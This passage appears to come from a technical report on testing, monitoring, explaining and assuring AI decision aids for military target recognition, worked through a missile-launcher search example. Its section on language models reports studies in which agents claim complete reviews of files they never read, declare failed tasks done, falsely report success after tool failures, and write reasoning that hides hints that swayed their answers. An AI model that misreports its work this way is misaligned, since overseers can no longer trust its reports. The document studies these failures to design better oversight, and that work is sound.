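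It is harder to notice an input that is complete and sharp but outside the operational design domain, such as an image of a snowy forest given to a model trained on images of deserts. A common type of monitor uses the compact numerical summary that a neural network computes for each image. It measures how far a new image's summary is from those of the training images and warns when the distance exceeds a threshold.

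If engineers set the threshold so that 1% of familiar vehicles exceed it, a search of 10,000 familiar vehicles produces 100 warnings, which is more than the analysts have time to examine. Counting the warnings by district works better. In a district of 200 vehicles, about two should exceed the threshold. If 40 do, the conditions have almost certainly changed, and the decision aid can issue one warning about the district instead of 40 about individual vehicles.

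A warning about low confidence cannot replace this check. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), by the German defence company Hensoldt and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, outlines a surveillance aid for submarines. When the aid cannot classify a fishing boat with a harpoon as civilian or military, it displays a warning and prompts the user for help. This works when the model has similar confidence in two classes. But the Air Force program that was right 25% of the time had 90% confidence, so it would have given no such warning.

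The last kind of failure is an output that looks normal but is wrong, such as a mobile crane marked as a launcher on a clear day. Only a comparison with something else can reveal it. The simplest comparison is with a rule, such as that a launcher cannot stand in a lake or move 100 kilometres in ten minutes. Such checks should run in separate software, so that a fault in the aid does not disable them too. SAE International's *Air Force tests fully autonomous UAS control system* (2018) describes a US Air Force test of this arrangement on a small drone. An "autonomy watchdog" from Johns Hopkins University monitored the commands the AI computer sent to the autopilot.

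The other option is a second method, which helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the aid's. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by fresh sessions of the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not clearly beat two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models. Song also cites research showing that when two language models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. For the launcher search, testers should measure how many of the aid's errors the second method repeats.

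Neither comparison finds missed launchers if it covers only the vehicles the aid marked. *Grading the Graders* (2026) points out that the most common checks can confirm a proposed answer but cannot prove that no answer is missing. The better aid leaves two or three launchers unmarked among nearly 9,950 vehicles. If the analysts spent their spare time on 27 unmarked vehicles chosen at random, they would have less than a 1% chance of finding a missed launcher. The second method therefore has to search all the images itself.

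### How often the monitor is wrong

A monitor also makes errors, and its false alarms can outnumber the errors it catches. Suppose an aid produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and the monitor catches 80% of the errors but also flags 10% of the correct outputs. The monitor then flags 40 wrong outputs and 95 correct ones, and misses 10 errors.

| | Aid wrong | Aid right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
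| Warning | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No warning | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Seven in ten warnings are false. The monitor is still useful, because the error rate among unflagged outputs is 1.2% instead of 5%. But at three minutes each, the 135 warnings take almost seven hours to examine, and the analysts have only four hours. They may also start to dismiss warnings because so many are false.

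Overall accuracy is a poor measure of both monitors and decision aids. This monitor classifies 895 of the 1,000 outputs correctly, while one that never warns would classify 950 correctly. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) therefore describes a checking model by two rates, the share of correct answers it accepts and the share of wrong answers it accepts. It finds that high accuracy alone does not make a checker worth using.

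A requirement for the monitor should follow from the time available and the errors a commander can tolerate. If *d* is the share of errors that it detects and *f* the share of correct outputs that it flags, then

warnings = 50*d* + 950*f*,

errors without a warning = 50 × (1 − *d*).

Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, the analysts can examine 80 warnings, and the commander accepts an error rate of at most 0.5% among the other 920 outputs. That allows 4.6 undetected errors, so the monitor has to detect at least 45.4 of the 50, or 91%. At most 34.6 of the 80 warnings can then be false, which is 3.6% of the correct outputs. The requirement would read: "On test outputs of which 5% are wrong, the monitor shall detect at least 91% of the errors and flag at most 3.6% of the correct outputs." The requirement also needs to limit delay, because a warning is useless after the strike.

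The requirement must state the 5% error rate because the value of a warning depends on it. If a better aid makes only ten errors in 1,000 outputs, the original monitor gives eight true warnings and 99 false ones. If snow raises the number of errors to 300, the monitor gives 240 true warnings and 70 false ones, but 60 of the 690 unflagged outputs are still wrong. That is 8.7%, more than seven times the usual rate, and an analyst who has learned to rely on unflagged outputs cannot tell that the rate has risen.

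The change in conditions does show in the total number of warnings, which rose from 135 to 310. If errors occur independently, chance alone would hardly ever produce more than about 165. A sensible second requirement is that the monitor report a possible change of conditions whenever the count exceeds that level.

### Systems that assess their own competence

A monitor of this kind reacts to outputs. Researchers have also tried to build systems that predict how well they will perform under given conditions. In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched a programme called Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML). DARPA (2019) said that autonomous systems at the time could not tell their operators when weather or lighting had affected their competence. The programme, which has ended, aimed to build systems that could report what they had learned, under which conditions, and how likely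 they were to succeed, according to DARPA's *CAML* page.

The defence company BAE Systems worked on one such system. Planer and Sierchio (2022), in *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability*, tested it on a network that estimated the distance to obstacles for a simulated self-driving car. They generated 80,000 images in conditions such as rain, snow, dusk and night, and trained the network on half of them. A second model then learned in which conditions the network performed well or badly. In use, the second model compared each new image with those conditions, predicted how well the network would perform and, if failure was likely, suggested an alternative.

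The second model identified more than 95% of the conditions that affected the network. Its performance forecasts fell in the right range 80% of the time with a coarse summary of the conditions and 99% of the time with full detail. Every image came from one simulator, so these results do not show whether the model would recognize a condition that nobody had simulated. Aviation Today (2020) reported that the developers also planned to apply the work to target recognition in satellite images, which is the task in the launcher search.

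*Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* (Conlon, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated reconnaissance drone that predicted how its mission would go by flying it 25 times in its own simulation. In calm air it predicted three visits to targets almost every time. In a wind of seven metres per second its predictions ranged from none to four. An operator who asked about the drone's chances of visiting at least three targets would be told "very good" in calm air and an even chance in that wind.

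The forecast took about 47 seconds for a 60-second mission, and a change in the weather or the task could invalidate it in flight, so it is more useful before take-off. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) argues that a competence signal has to warn before reliability falls. This may be fairly easy for the launcher search, because a weather forecast can show an hour ahead which districts will be under thick cloud.

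Developers can train a second network to predict whether a classifier has labelled an individual image correctly. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) compared this with using the classifier's own class probability. Participants labelled images together with a classifier that requested help when it seemed likely to be wrong. Both versions were right 80% of the time. With the trained self-assessment, trust rose by about 40% and the team's performance by about 5%. The performance gain is what matters for a decision aid, and it comes from two rounds with only eight participants each.

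### Whether language models find and admit their mistakes

An easy way to monitor a language model would be to ask it to check its own answers. Most of the recent evidence on this comes from agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in many steps using software tools. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) examined ten agents on command-line tasks in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* The agents checked 99.5% of their complete solutions. They detected 61% of the wrong solutions and later repaired about half of the ones they detected. When they reported an error, they were right 93% of the time, but only 52% of the solutions that passed their checks were correct.

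Here warnings are reliable and a pass is nearly useless, the reverse of the monitor in the table. The agents wrongly flagged just under 10% of correct solutions, almost the same rate as the monitor, but roughly 70% of their first solutions were wrong, as their averages imply. If only 50 of 1,000 outputs were wrong, agents with the same detection and false-alarm rates would give 31 true warnings and 93 false ones, and miss 19 errors. A vendor who tells a military buyer that 93% of warnings were correct should also state how often the aid was wrong to begin with.

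Models may overlook an error because it is their own. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put the same mistake either in a user's message or in the model's own reply. On average, 14 open models corrected it 64.5% less often when it was in their own reply, and adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed most of the gap. But when Tsui took errors that models had really made and presented them as someone else's, the models still missed most of them, catching only 4% to 11%.

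Telling a model to look for faults somewhat reduces its overconfidence. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), each of three models estimated whether agents built on it had solved programming tasks. Gemini 3 Pro expected success 77% of the time, when the true rate was 22%. Telling the models to look for bugs made all three less overconfident. However, GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates equally for good and bad solutions, and ordinary recalibration would have worked much better. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that several leading models grew more overconfident as they worked through a task.

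A model can also misreport what it has done. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files, and counted a file as read if the agent had seen a single line found only in that file. Even by this lenient measure, agents left files unread in 68% of 1,140 runs. In 80% of those runs, the final report either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. The agents were under no pressure to hide anything. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of those that had read every file. Similarly, an aid in the launcher search could report that it had searched all districts when it had skipped two, and any launchers there would go unseen.

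More capable models are not necessarily more likely to admit failure. *CURA* (2026) compares two agents on 361 computer tasks. The weaker agent solved 113 and declared failure 142 times, while the stronger one solved 290, failed 71, and never declared failure. In *EngiWorld* (2026), a set of engineering tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol declared the work complete in 87% of its failed runs, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 74%. *AutoBuddy* (2026) finds that the newer GPT-6 models stand out for stopping to ask, though they sometimes do so needlessly, as when they mistake two separate requests about one account for a contradiction.

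Requiring a set format for reports can greatly reduce false claims of success. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 tasks in which a tool had visibly failed, for example because an attachment was missing. With ordinary instructions, 22.8% of replies falsely claimed success. Asking the models to be open about failures reduced this to 9.3%, and requiring each reply to state its status, evidence, limitation and next action reduced it to 0.8%.

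In the three models the researchers examined more closely, the false claims came mostly from tasks where the user demanded a definite choice or asked the model to conceal the failure. An officer who insists on a yes or no answer could have the same effect. The tool failed in every task, so the study did not test whether the required format would also make models report nonexistent problems.

### What an error report should contain

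A message such as "Error 14: degraded performance" tells an analyst almost nothing. A useful report adds to the four fields of Zhu and colleagues the recommendations affected and the seriousness of the fault. In the launcher search it might read:

- **What failed:** The infrared camera over the northern district has sent no images since 14:10.
- **Recommendations affected:** Marks 31 to 36, and every vehicle in the district left unmarked since 14:10.
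- **Seriousness:** High. Two of the six marks are already on the officer's target list.
- **What still works:** The daylight search in the north, and the full search everywhere else.
- **What to do next:** Hold the two marks and ask for a drone to fly over the district.

The unmarked vehicles are easy to forget because nobody received a recommendation about them. The report should also go to whoever can act on it. The officer needs to know about the two marks on the target list but has little use for information about the camera's condition.

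Ordinary software should fill in these fields from recorded events. If a language model phrases the report, it should not supply the facts. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) cites Hasan and Biswas, who similarly recommend tying an agent's status reports to the record of its commands and to checks of the system's actual state. To test the reports, engineers can introduce 100 known faults and count how often the aid names the right component and lists exactly the right marks within, say, 30 seconds.

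### Recalling advice and continuing safely

By the time a monitor detects a fault, some bad advice may already have been passed on. The aid must therefore record who receives each mark, including other software, because modern systems forward data automatically. When it withdraws a mark, it should notify every recipient, ask for confirmation and alert a named person if a recipient does not confirm. The mark should stay visible with a warning. If it disappeared, an officer who had already written down the coordinates might not realize that the recall applied to them.

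If a self-test fails, all advice issued since the last successful test is in doubt, so the amount to recall depends on how often the aid tests itself. An aid that issues 53 marks evenly over two hours and tests itself every ten minutes has to recall four or five of them after a failed test. If it tests itself only at the start, it may have to recall all 53.

The aid then needs a degraded mode, a reduced way of working that is still safe. Without its infrared camera, it might continue with daylight images under separate, looser error limits. Testers must measure those limits in advance, and the screen must show which mode is active. *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components* describes safeguards built into autonomous vehicles that keep their behaviour safe when a component malfunctions.

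What counts as safe depends on the mission. An aid that stops marking vehicles protects truck drivers but leaves the launchers free to fire. In the airspace case, software that stops directing weapons when it loses a radar may let a drone through. People also can't always take over. The European agency wants operators trained as the main backup, but without the aid the two analysts would miss nearly all the launchers. A realistic fallback would be to search only the few places where launchers are most likely to be and report the rest as not searched.

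The agency measures availability, the share of time a system is usable, as

availability = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR),

where MTTF is the mean time to failure and MTTR the mean time to recovery. An aid that runs for 99 hours and then fails for one hour is 99% available. So is an aid that fails for 36 seconds in every hour. The long failure could wipe out half of a two-hour search, while the short ones would barely delay it. A requirement should therefore limit the longest interruption as well.

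### Logs that allow reconstruction

After a mistaken strike, investigators need to know what the aid displayed and why. Hensoldt and Fraunhofer IOSB include logging in their traceability principle for this kind of system. For each mark in the launcher search, the log should hold the image, the model's version and settings, the raw score, the confidence shown, any warnings, and what the analyst did and when. For a language model, it should also hold the exact question and answer, because asking again may produce a different answer.

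The European Defence Agency suggests computing a checksum of the model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and comparing it with the original checksum before each run. If the log stores the checksum, investigators can tell which version was running, even if the programme replaces its models every month. The log should be kept on separate hardware so that it survives if the aid crashes.

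A tester can check the log by picking 100 old marks and asking an engineer who was not involved to reproduce each score and screen from the records alone. The tester then measures the share reproduced successfully. The first use of these records is in investigating a single case, where an investigator can tell whether the aid gave no warning or the analyst dismissed one. The records can later support monitoring across a whole fleet.

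## Explanations that can be checked

A log can show an investigator that the aid marked a vehicle at 14:10 with a confidence of 0.9, but the investigator needs an explanation to understand why. The requirement "the aid shall explain its outputs" is too easy to meet, because a fluent paragraph satisfies it even if the paragraph is untrue or useless to the reader. A better requirement is based on the question each reader has to answer.

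### What each person needs to find out

JSP 936 requires project teams to identify everyone who interacts with an AI system and to work out how much each must understand. The Ministry of Defence adds that explanations should suit the reader, since not everyone needs to know every aspect of the design.

In the launcher search, people need different explanations depending on their role. The analyst must decide whether to accept a mark, and the commander needs to know what a recommendation assumes. The legal adviser needs to know what supports classifying the vehicle as a launcher, and the investigator needs to know what happened. The Air Force trials show why the commander needs to see assumptions. The tool that assigned an infrared weapon without accounting for cloud was in effect assuming a clear sky, and an officer who saw that assumption in writing could have checked it against the weather.

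The investigator's question is the hardest to answer. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, distinguish between explanations drawn from the process that made the decision and rationalizations that a separate process constructs afterwards. They think a plausible rationalization is good enough for someone puzzled by a service robot, but not for an investigator, who needs to know the true process. Investigators also need to know how training led to the error. If a military robot mistakes a turtle for a weapon, finding the cause in the training data may help them predict where else it will make the same mistake.

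*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for DARPA, suggests testing an explanation by having people look for bugs and odd cases or predict what the AI will decide. Planting the errors in advance makes it possible to write this test as a requirement. The limits below are invented.

| Person | Planted error | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 10 mobile cranes among 40 marks | Rejects at least 8 cranes and at most 2 launchers, at three minutes per mark |
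| Commander | One false assumption in each of 10 plans | Finds at least 9, at two minutes per plan |
| Legal adviser | 5 of 20 files present one image as two separate sources | Finds all 5, at ten minutes per file |
| Investigator | A batch of wrongly labelled training images | Traces a false mark to the batch within two days |

Each test needs a second group of analysts who work without the explanation, because good analysts might spot eight cranes from the images alone. Without the limit on rejected launchers, an explanation could pass by making analysts suspicious of everything.

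These tests measure the user and the aid together, so they do not isolate a property of the aid. But an engineer can test whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produced the output, without involving users.

### What the main techniques show

Software can highlight evidence in an image by covering one patch at a time, measuring how far the launcher score falls, and colouring the patches that mattered most. Sheh and Monteath point out that such a map shows which features a model used but not how it used them. If the patch over the back of a vehicle is coloured, the model could have responded to launch rails or to the shadow of a crane's arm.

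The aid can also display the training images closest to the new one in the network's numerical summary. If four of the ten closest images are cranes, the analyst has a reason to look again. If all ten show vehicles beside forest roads, the model may have learned to recognize the road.

Another technique finds a counterfactual, the smallest change that would reverse the answer. Counterfactuals are easiest to see in an inherently readable model, one whose whole calculation a person can follow. Suppose a scorecard gives four points for visible launch rails, two for a length over ten metres, one for four or more axles and one for standing beside a forest road, and the aid marks any vehicle with at least six points. A vehicle with all four features scores eight. Without the road it would score seven and still be marked, but without the rails it would score four and would not be marked. Removing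 any other single feature would not reverse the answer.

The scorecard is completely faithful, but in practice a neural network will still have to detect whether rails are visible. The opaque part is now smaller, and an analyst can check its output by looking at the picture.

For text, the aid can cite a source for each statement, and provenance records let the reader trace that source. A correct citation shows that the statement has support, but not that the model relied on the source. The legal adviser mainly needs to know that the statement has support, while the investigator also needs to know what the model relied on. The Ministry of Defence recommends identifying what sources an operator has besides the AI's advice, because this indicates how much influence the advice may have.

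Finally, many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A chain of thought is the easiest kind of explanation to read but one of the hardest to verify.

### A good and a poor explanation of one alert

Suppose the aid marks a vehicle and displays this explanation: "Very likely a missile launcher. Its size, shape and location are typical of a launcher, and several sources support the identification." The analyst cannot disprove any of it. Mobile cranes are similar in size and shape, and the "several sources" could be one image processed by several programs.

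A better explanation of the same mark might read:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Observed | Two parallel rails about nine metres long, outlined on the image |
| Inferred | The vehicle is a launcher. No missile is visible |
| Evidence against | No support vehicles within 500 metres |
| Main alternative | Mobile crane, as in three of the ten most similar training images |
| Effect of changes | Covering the rails lowers the score from 0.93 to 0.31. Covering the road lowers it to 0.90 |
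| Sources | One satellite image from 13:40. Both detectors used it, so they count as one source |

An analyst can compare the outlined rails with the picture in seconds and may see that they are the folded arm of a crane. The legal adviser learns that the whole case depends on one image. The investigator can repeat the covering test later. The analyst has only three minutes per mark, so the screen should show the picture, the observation and the main alternative first, and keep the rest in the full record.

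### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Testers cannot establish that an explanation is faithful just by reading it. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) notes that an answer can be complete and correct even though the stated reasoning did not cause it, so testers have to intervene and see what changes. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) uses the term mechanistic faithfulness for the stronger property that the stated steps carry the computation that leads to the action. Behavioural faithfulness is a weaker property that testers can assess from the recorded steps and outputs alone.

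The simplest intervention is to cover the cited feature and run the aid again. But covering any part of an image can disturb a classifier, so the test needs a comparison. Suppose 70 of 100 marks disappear when testers cover the cited feature, and 25 disappear when they cover an uncited patch of the same size. Only the difference, 45 marks, is evidence that the cited features mattered. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports the same problem with language models. Disrupting the format of the written reasoning was enough to change the models' behaviour, so a raw count of changed answers greatly exaggerated how much the models depended on the reasoning's content. A comparison with neutral filler text showed only a modest dependence.

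The test can also miss a feature that matters. If the rails and a lifting arm are each enough to produce a mark, covering only one of them will not remove it. Testers should therefore cover cited features together as well as separately.

An explanation meets a more demanding test if it helps someone predict what the system will do when the input changes. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. The language model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were called "max" and "min". If the names caused the error, renaming the parameters should remove it. With the names "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30 responses.

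Karvonen and colleagues automated this kind of investigation and produced thousands of explanations, each with its own experiments. They asked an AI predictor whether edits would change a model's behaviour. They counted an edit as changing the behaviour if the behaviour's rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by at most 15. Access to any of three interpretability tools, which translate a network's internal activity into words or labelled features, did not improve the predictor's performance. The cause and the behaviour usually both appeared in the tools' outputs but were rarely connected. One tool's outputs contained an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

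The study's tools could only read the network, because a predictor allowed to run experiments could have found the answer directly. A programme office with access to its aid can run such experiments. When a mark is questionable, the office should rerun the aid with changed inputs before relying on a description of the network's internal state. A full investigation in the study cost about one or two dollars.

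In the launcher search, a tester could edit 100 images so that half of the edits remove the mark, then ask people to predict which edits do. If they predict no better with the explanation than without it, the explanation has given them no useful information about the aid.

### Whether written reasoning reveals what drove the answer

To test a language model's written reasoning, researchers usually ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint added, such as a note that a professor favours B. If the model switches to B, the hint almost certainly influenced it, and a faithful account of its reasoning should mention the hint.

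In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned 25% of the hints that had influenced its answers, and DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites these figures and extends the test to 12 reasoning models, 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed a model's answer to the suggested one, the models acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's parameter count was a poor guide to how often it acknowledged hints.

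Models acknowledged a hint that came from illicit access to the answer key 79.4% of the time, but acknowledged an expert's opinion only 53.9% of the time and a claim about their own earlier answer only 35.5%. These last two are the hints a military staff is most likely to give by accident. An officer may mention that a senior analyst has already called the vehicle a launcher. If the model agrees for that reason but its explanation cites only rails and axles, the analyst's opinion will look to the officer like independent evidence.

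A keyword search also found the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Keywords are a crude measure, but the gap appeared in all 12 models. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) points out that the reasoning text is less useful for monitoring if models filter information between it and the visible answer. A decision aid should therefore log the reasoning text for investigators, and testers should score what the officer sees.

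The percentages depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment, almost twice its earlier result. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgment. A second method of judging the same 10,276 cases gave an overall rate of 82.6%. The models tested are also no longer the latest. A programme office therefore needs its own test, using the hints its officers are likely to give. If a model acknowledges the hint in all of 60 influenced answers, testers can be 95% confident that it fails to do so in fewer than about 5% of such answers. Obtaining 60 influenced answers would take roughly 135 to 300 hinted questions, based on how often hints influenced Young's models.

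Even honest reasoning can be hard to interpret. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, restarted small models 50 times from each step of their solutions to mathematics problems and measured how often they still reached the same answer. In one solution, two steps with similar wording raised the possibility of a mistake. The first made no difference, while the second increased the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Language models asked to pick out the important steps did somewhat better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score possible given the measurements. An officer skimming a page of reasoning would probably be no better at picking out those steps.

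*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) finds no consistent association between faithfulness and correctness across models and data sets, so unfaithful reasoning is not a dependable sign of a wrong answer. A faithfulness test can show whether an investigator may rely on the written reasoning, but an analyst still needs another way to catch a false mark.

### Whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

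Explaining an AI's advice adds little to people's performance on average. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles on classification tasks. People did better with explained AI advice than with no help. But in the comparison with unexplained advice of the same kind, which covered 7,706 participants, explanations improved performance only slightly. The type of explanation made no significant difference, and studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains.

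An explanation may help people accept right advice but also lead them to accept wrong advice, and an average can hide these opposite effects. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They had 240 people judge used-car prices with the help of an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Rejection of wrong advice fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants made better decisions overall because they agreed more often with an AI that was usually right.

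Some participants also saw separate verdicts based on the car's photographs and its specifications. This raised the acceptance of right advice by 4.9 percentage points but lowered the rejection of wrong advice by 6.1. If *p* is the share of advice that is right, the net gain in correct decisions is

4.9 × *p* − 6.1 × (1 − *p*),

which is positive only when *p* is above about 55%. With the better launcher aid, whose marks are right 90% of the time, the analysts would gain 3.8 points. With the first one, at 32%, they would lose 2.6. Analysts would not react exactly as car buyers do, but the calculation shows why the same display can help with one aid and do harm with another.

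The harm came from cases in which the two verdicts agreed. In those cases, showing the verdicts lowered the rejection rate for wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%, even though agreement was unrelated to accuracy in this experiment and both verdicts came from the same model. The figures for wrong advice are imprecise because they rest on only 16 cars. They still support the rule, given in the good explanation above, that two detectors using the same image count as one source.

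Visible disagreement had no effect on the car buyers, but *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which people questioned the AI when its visual and written explanations conflicted. In that experiment, misleading pictures persuaded people more than errors in text did. If that holds for analysts, a wrong highlight on an image may be especially dangerous.

Other recent work also finds that explanations persuade. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes an experiment in which plain recommendations improved evaluators' decisions. Adding a narrative explanation did not improve their decisions, but it made them follow the advice more often, even when it was wrong. The extra information in the high-scoring MAST displays likewise raised ratings without clearly improving performance.

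"Black Box Warfare" tested the most relevant participants, 2,015 Israeli military personnel using a replica of a real targeting aid. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they showed strong aversion to the algorithm's advice rather than automation bias, especially when a strike risked high collateral damage. Explanation features reduced this aversion, which would be an improvement if the soldiers had been rejecting good advice but harmful if the advice were wrong. The finding does not rule out automation bias in the field. Soldiers in an experiment consider a limited number of cases, while the Army targeter who ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" had used Maven as part of the job.

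The results may have been disappointing partly because of what the explanations contained. Mishra and colleagues suggest that theirs described how the system reached its advice but gave no further evidence about the car. The good explanation of the launcher mark is meant to avoid this problem by directing the analyst to something visible in the image. It is only a promising design until a test shows that analysts reject more cranes with it.

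Such a test should record the analyst's judgment before and after the aid's output appears. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses this approach with drone security operators. One of its measures shows when people abandon a correct first judgment for wrong advice. A requirement could state that the explanation shall increase the share of false marks that analysts reject without reducing the share of true marks they accept.

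### Whether users may act on opaque advice

Some people hold that nobody can responsibly act on advice without knowing the reasons for it. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, describes the worry that users who cannot follow how a system reached an output are less able to respond to an error as it develops, and that opacity also makes an operation harder to assess afterwards. Sheh and Monteath urge "extreme caution" with techniques that cannot supply true reasons when the purpose is investigation or legal compliance.

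The Ministry of Defence takes a different view in JSP 936. It accepts that individual machine-learning decisions can be difficult or impossible to explain in human terms, and states: "What matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems." Testing can establish the overall level of risk even when nobody can explain an individual output. The directive still requires enough understanding for responsible use.

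Despite these worries, Wood also argues that trust does not require transparency, because an opaque system that works as intended across a great many test conditions deserves trust in its capability and reliability. People trust one another without seeing into each other's minds, and a system that gives misleading explanations may deserve less trust than one that gives none. The comparison with people is only partly convincing, because a commander can question a staff officer and hold them responsible. But human explanations are often rationalizations too, so questioning the officer helps less than it seems to.

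The case for relying on tested performance is stronger when outputs are frequent, similar and can be compared with the truth. Pilots do not need the flight computer's reasons during a catapult launch. Marking vehicles in open desert is harder, but engineers can likewise measure the error rate over thousands of cases. Explanations have done little to improve decisions in experiments, so a programme with limited money should reduce the false-positive rate before paying for written explanations of every mark.

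A test record's one serious weakness is that it applies equally to every mark. At 90% precision, about five of the 53 marks are wrong, and the record cannot show which. A legal adviser judging one vehicle needs evidence about that vehicle. This is a good reason to show the image, the time it was taken and the alternatives, but it does not require explaining the network's inner workings. Much of the dispute comes from treating these two kinds of explanation as the same.

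Reasons matter more when the aid recommends a course of action. Each plan is nearly unique, and nobody learns how the rejected plans would have turned out, so the commander has much less of a test record to rely on and has to judge the plan by its assumptions. The aid must therefore state them. Ordinary software can check some of these assumptions, such as the weather and the range of each weapon, against current data.

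Investigators, more than anyone else, need to know how the model actually reached its output. After a mistaken strike on a truck, knowing that 90% of marks are right does not help them find the cause or prevent another mistake. If the model is a neural network, they may never get a complete answer. But with the logged image and the exact version of the model, they can cover the supposed rails, run the model again and see whether the mark disappears.

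## Testing and the assurance case

Before an armed force fields the aid, an official must decide whether the test results justify using it. Tests can never cover every image the aid will process. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists reasons why comprehensive testing no longer works for many AI components. For example, a small change in the input can change the output, some models are too opaque to inspect, and developers keep altering the system. The official therefore needs an argument for why the tests that engineers did run support the commander's intended use. An assurance case puts that argument in writing so that others can check it for flaws.

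### An assurance case for the launcher search

The main claim has to name the use, the conditions and the version of the software. For the launcher search, the claim might be: "In open desert under a clear sky, version 3.2 of the aid is trustworthy enough to give two trained analysts, who have a combined four hours, a list of possible launchers among about 10,000 vehicles."

Nobody can test this claim directly, so engineers divide it into sub-claims they can test. Each sub-claim needs evidence and an assumption that makes the evidence relevant to the real search. A defeater is a fact that would make the sub-claim false or the evidence irrelevant.

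| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aid marks at most 0.053% of other vehicles | No marks on 5,650 independent test vehicles | The test vehicles resemble those in the search area | The enemy brings in a type of crane that the test set lacks |
| The aid marks at least 95% of launchers | No misses among 59 independent launchers | Launchers stand in the open | Crews start to use camouflage nets |
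| Marks shown at 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time | Testers compare 380 such marks with the truth | Launchers are as common as in the test | Strikes destroy most of the launchers |
| The aid warns when conditions leave its stated domain | Tests with haze, snow and a faulty sensor | These tests cover the likely changes | Smoke from burning oil, which nobody tested |
| Two analysts can check every mark in time | A timed trial over a full shift | Both analysts are available | One of them gets another task |
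| The aid in use is the aid that passed | Checksums in the log | Nobody changes the settings | A software update |

The sub-claim about the analysts belongs in the case, even though it is not about the machine, because Tate's definition of trustworthiness includes correct use by the intended users.

If one vehicle in 200 is a launcher, the first two rates imply that at least 90% of the marked vehicles are launchers. No test can show that 90% is good enough, so the assurance case should name the person who judged that it is.

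A reviewer might notice that nothing in the table covers decoys. The team could then add results from a decoy test or narrow the claim to enemies who don't use decoys, though the narrower claim would be of little use to a commander. Finding gaps like this is probably the main benefit of writing an assurance case. People outside the project are more likely to find them, because a team that has already promised delivery will tend to write a case to persuade.

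### How many test vehicles are enough

The limit of 0.053% is the false-positive rate at which nine in ten marks are launchers. Suppose that an aid's true rate is exactly at this limit. The chance that it makes no mistake on *n* vehicles is (1 − 0.00053)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence choose *n* so that this chance is no more than 5%:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.00053) ≈ 5,650.

An aid that makes no mistake on 5,650 vehicles therefore passes. If the testers want to allow one mistake, they must also count the chance of making exactly one. With *f* as the limit, the condition is

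(1 − *f*)ⁿ + *n* × *f* × (1 − *f*)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05,

which requires about 8,950 vehicles.

The smaller test is cheaper, but good aids often fail it. The last column of the table below gives the chance of passing for an aid whose true rate is 0.01%, about a fifth of the limit.

| Mistakes allowed | Vehicles needed | Chance that the good aid passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,650 | 57% |
| 1 | 8,950 | 77% |
| 2 | 11,880 | 88% |
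| 5 | 19,840 | 98% |

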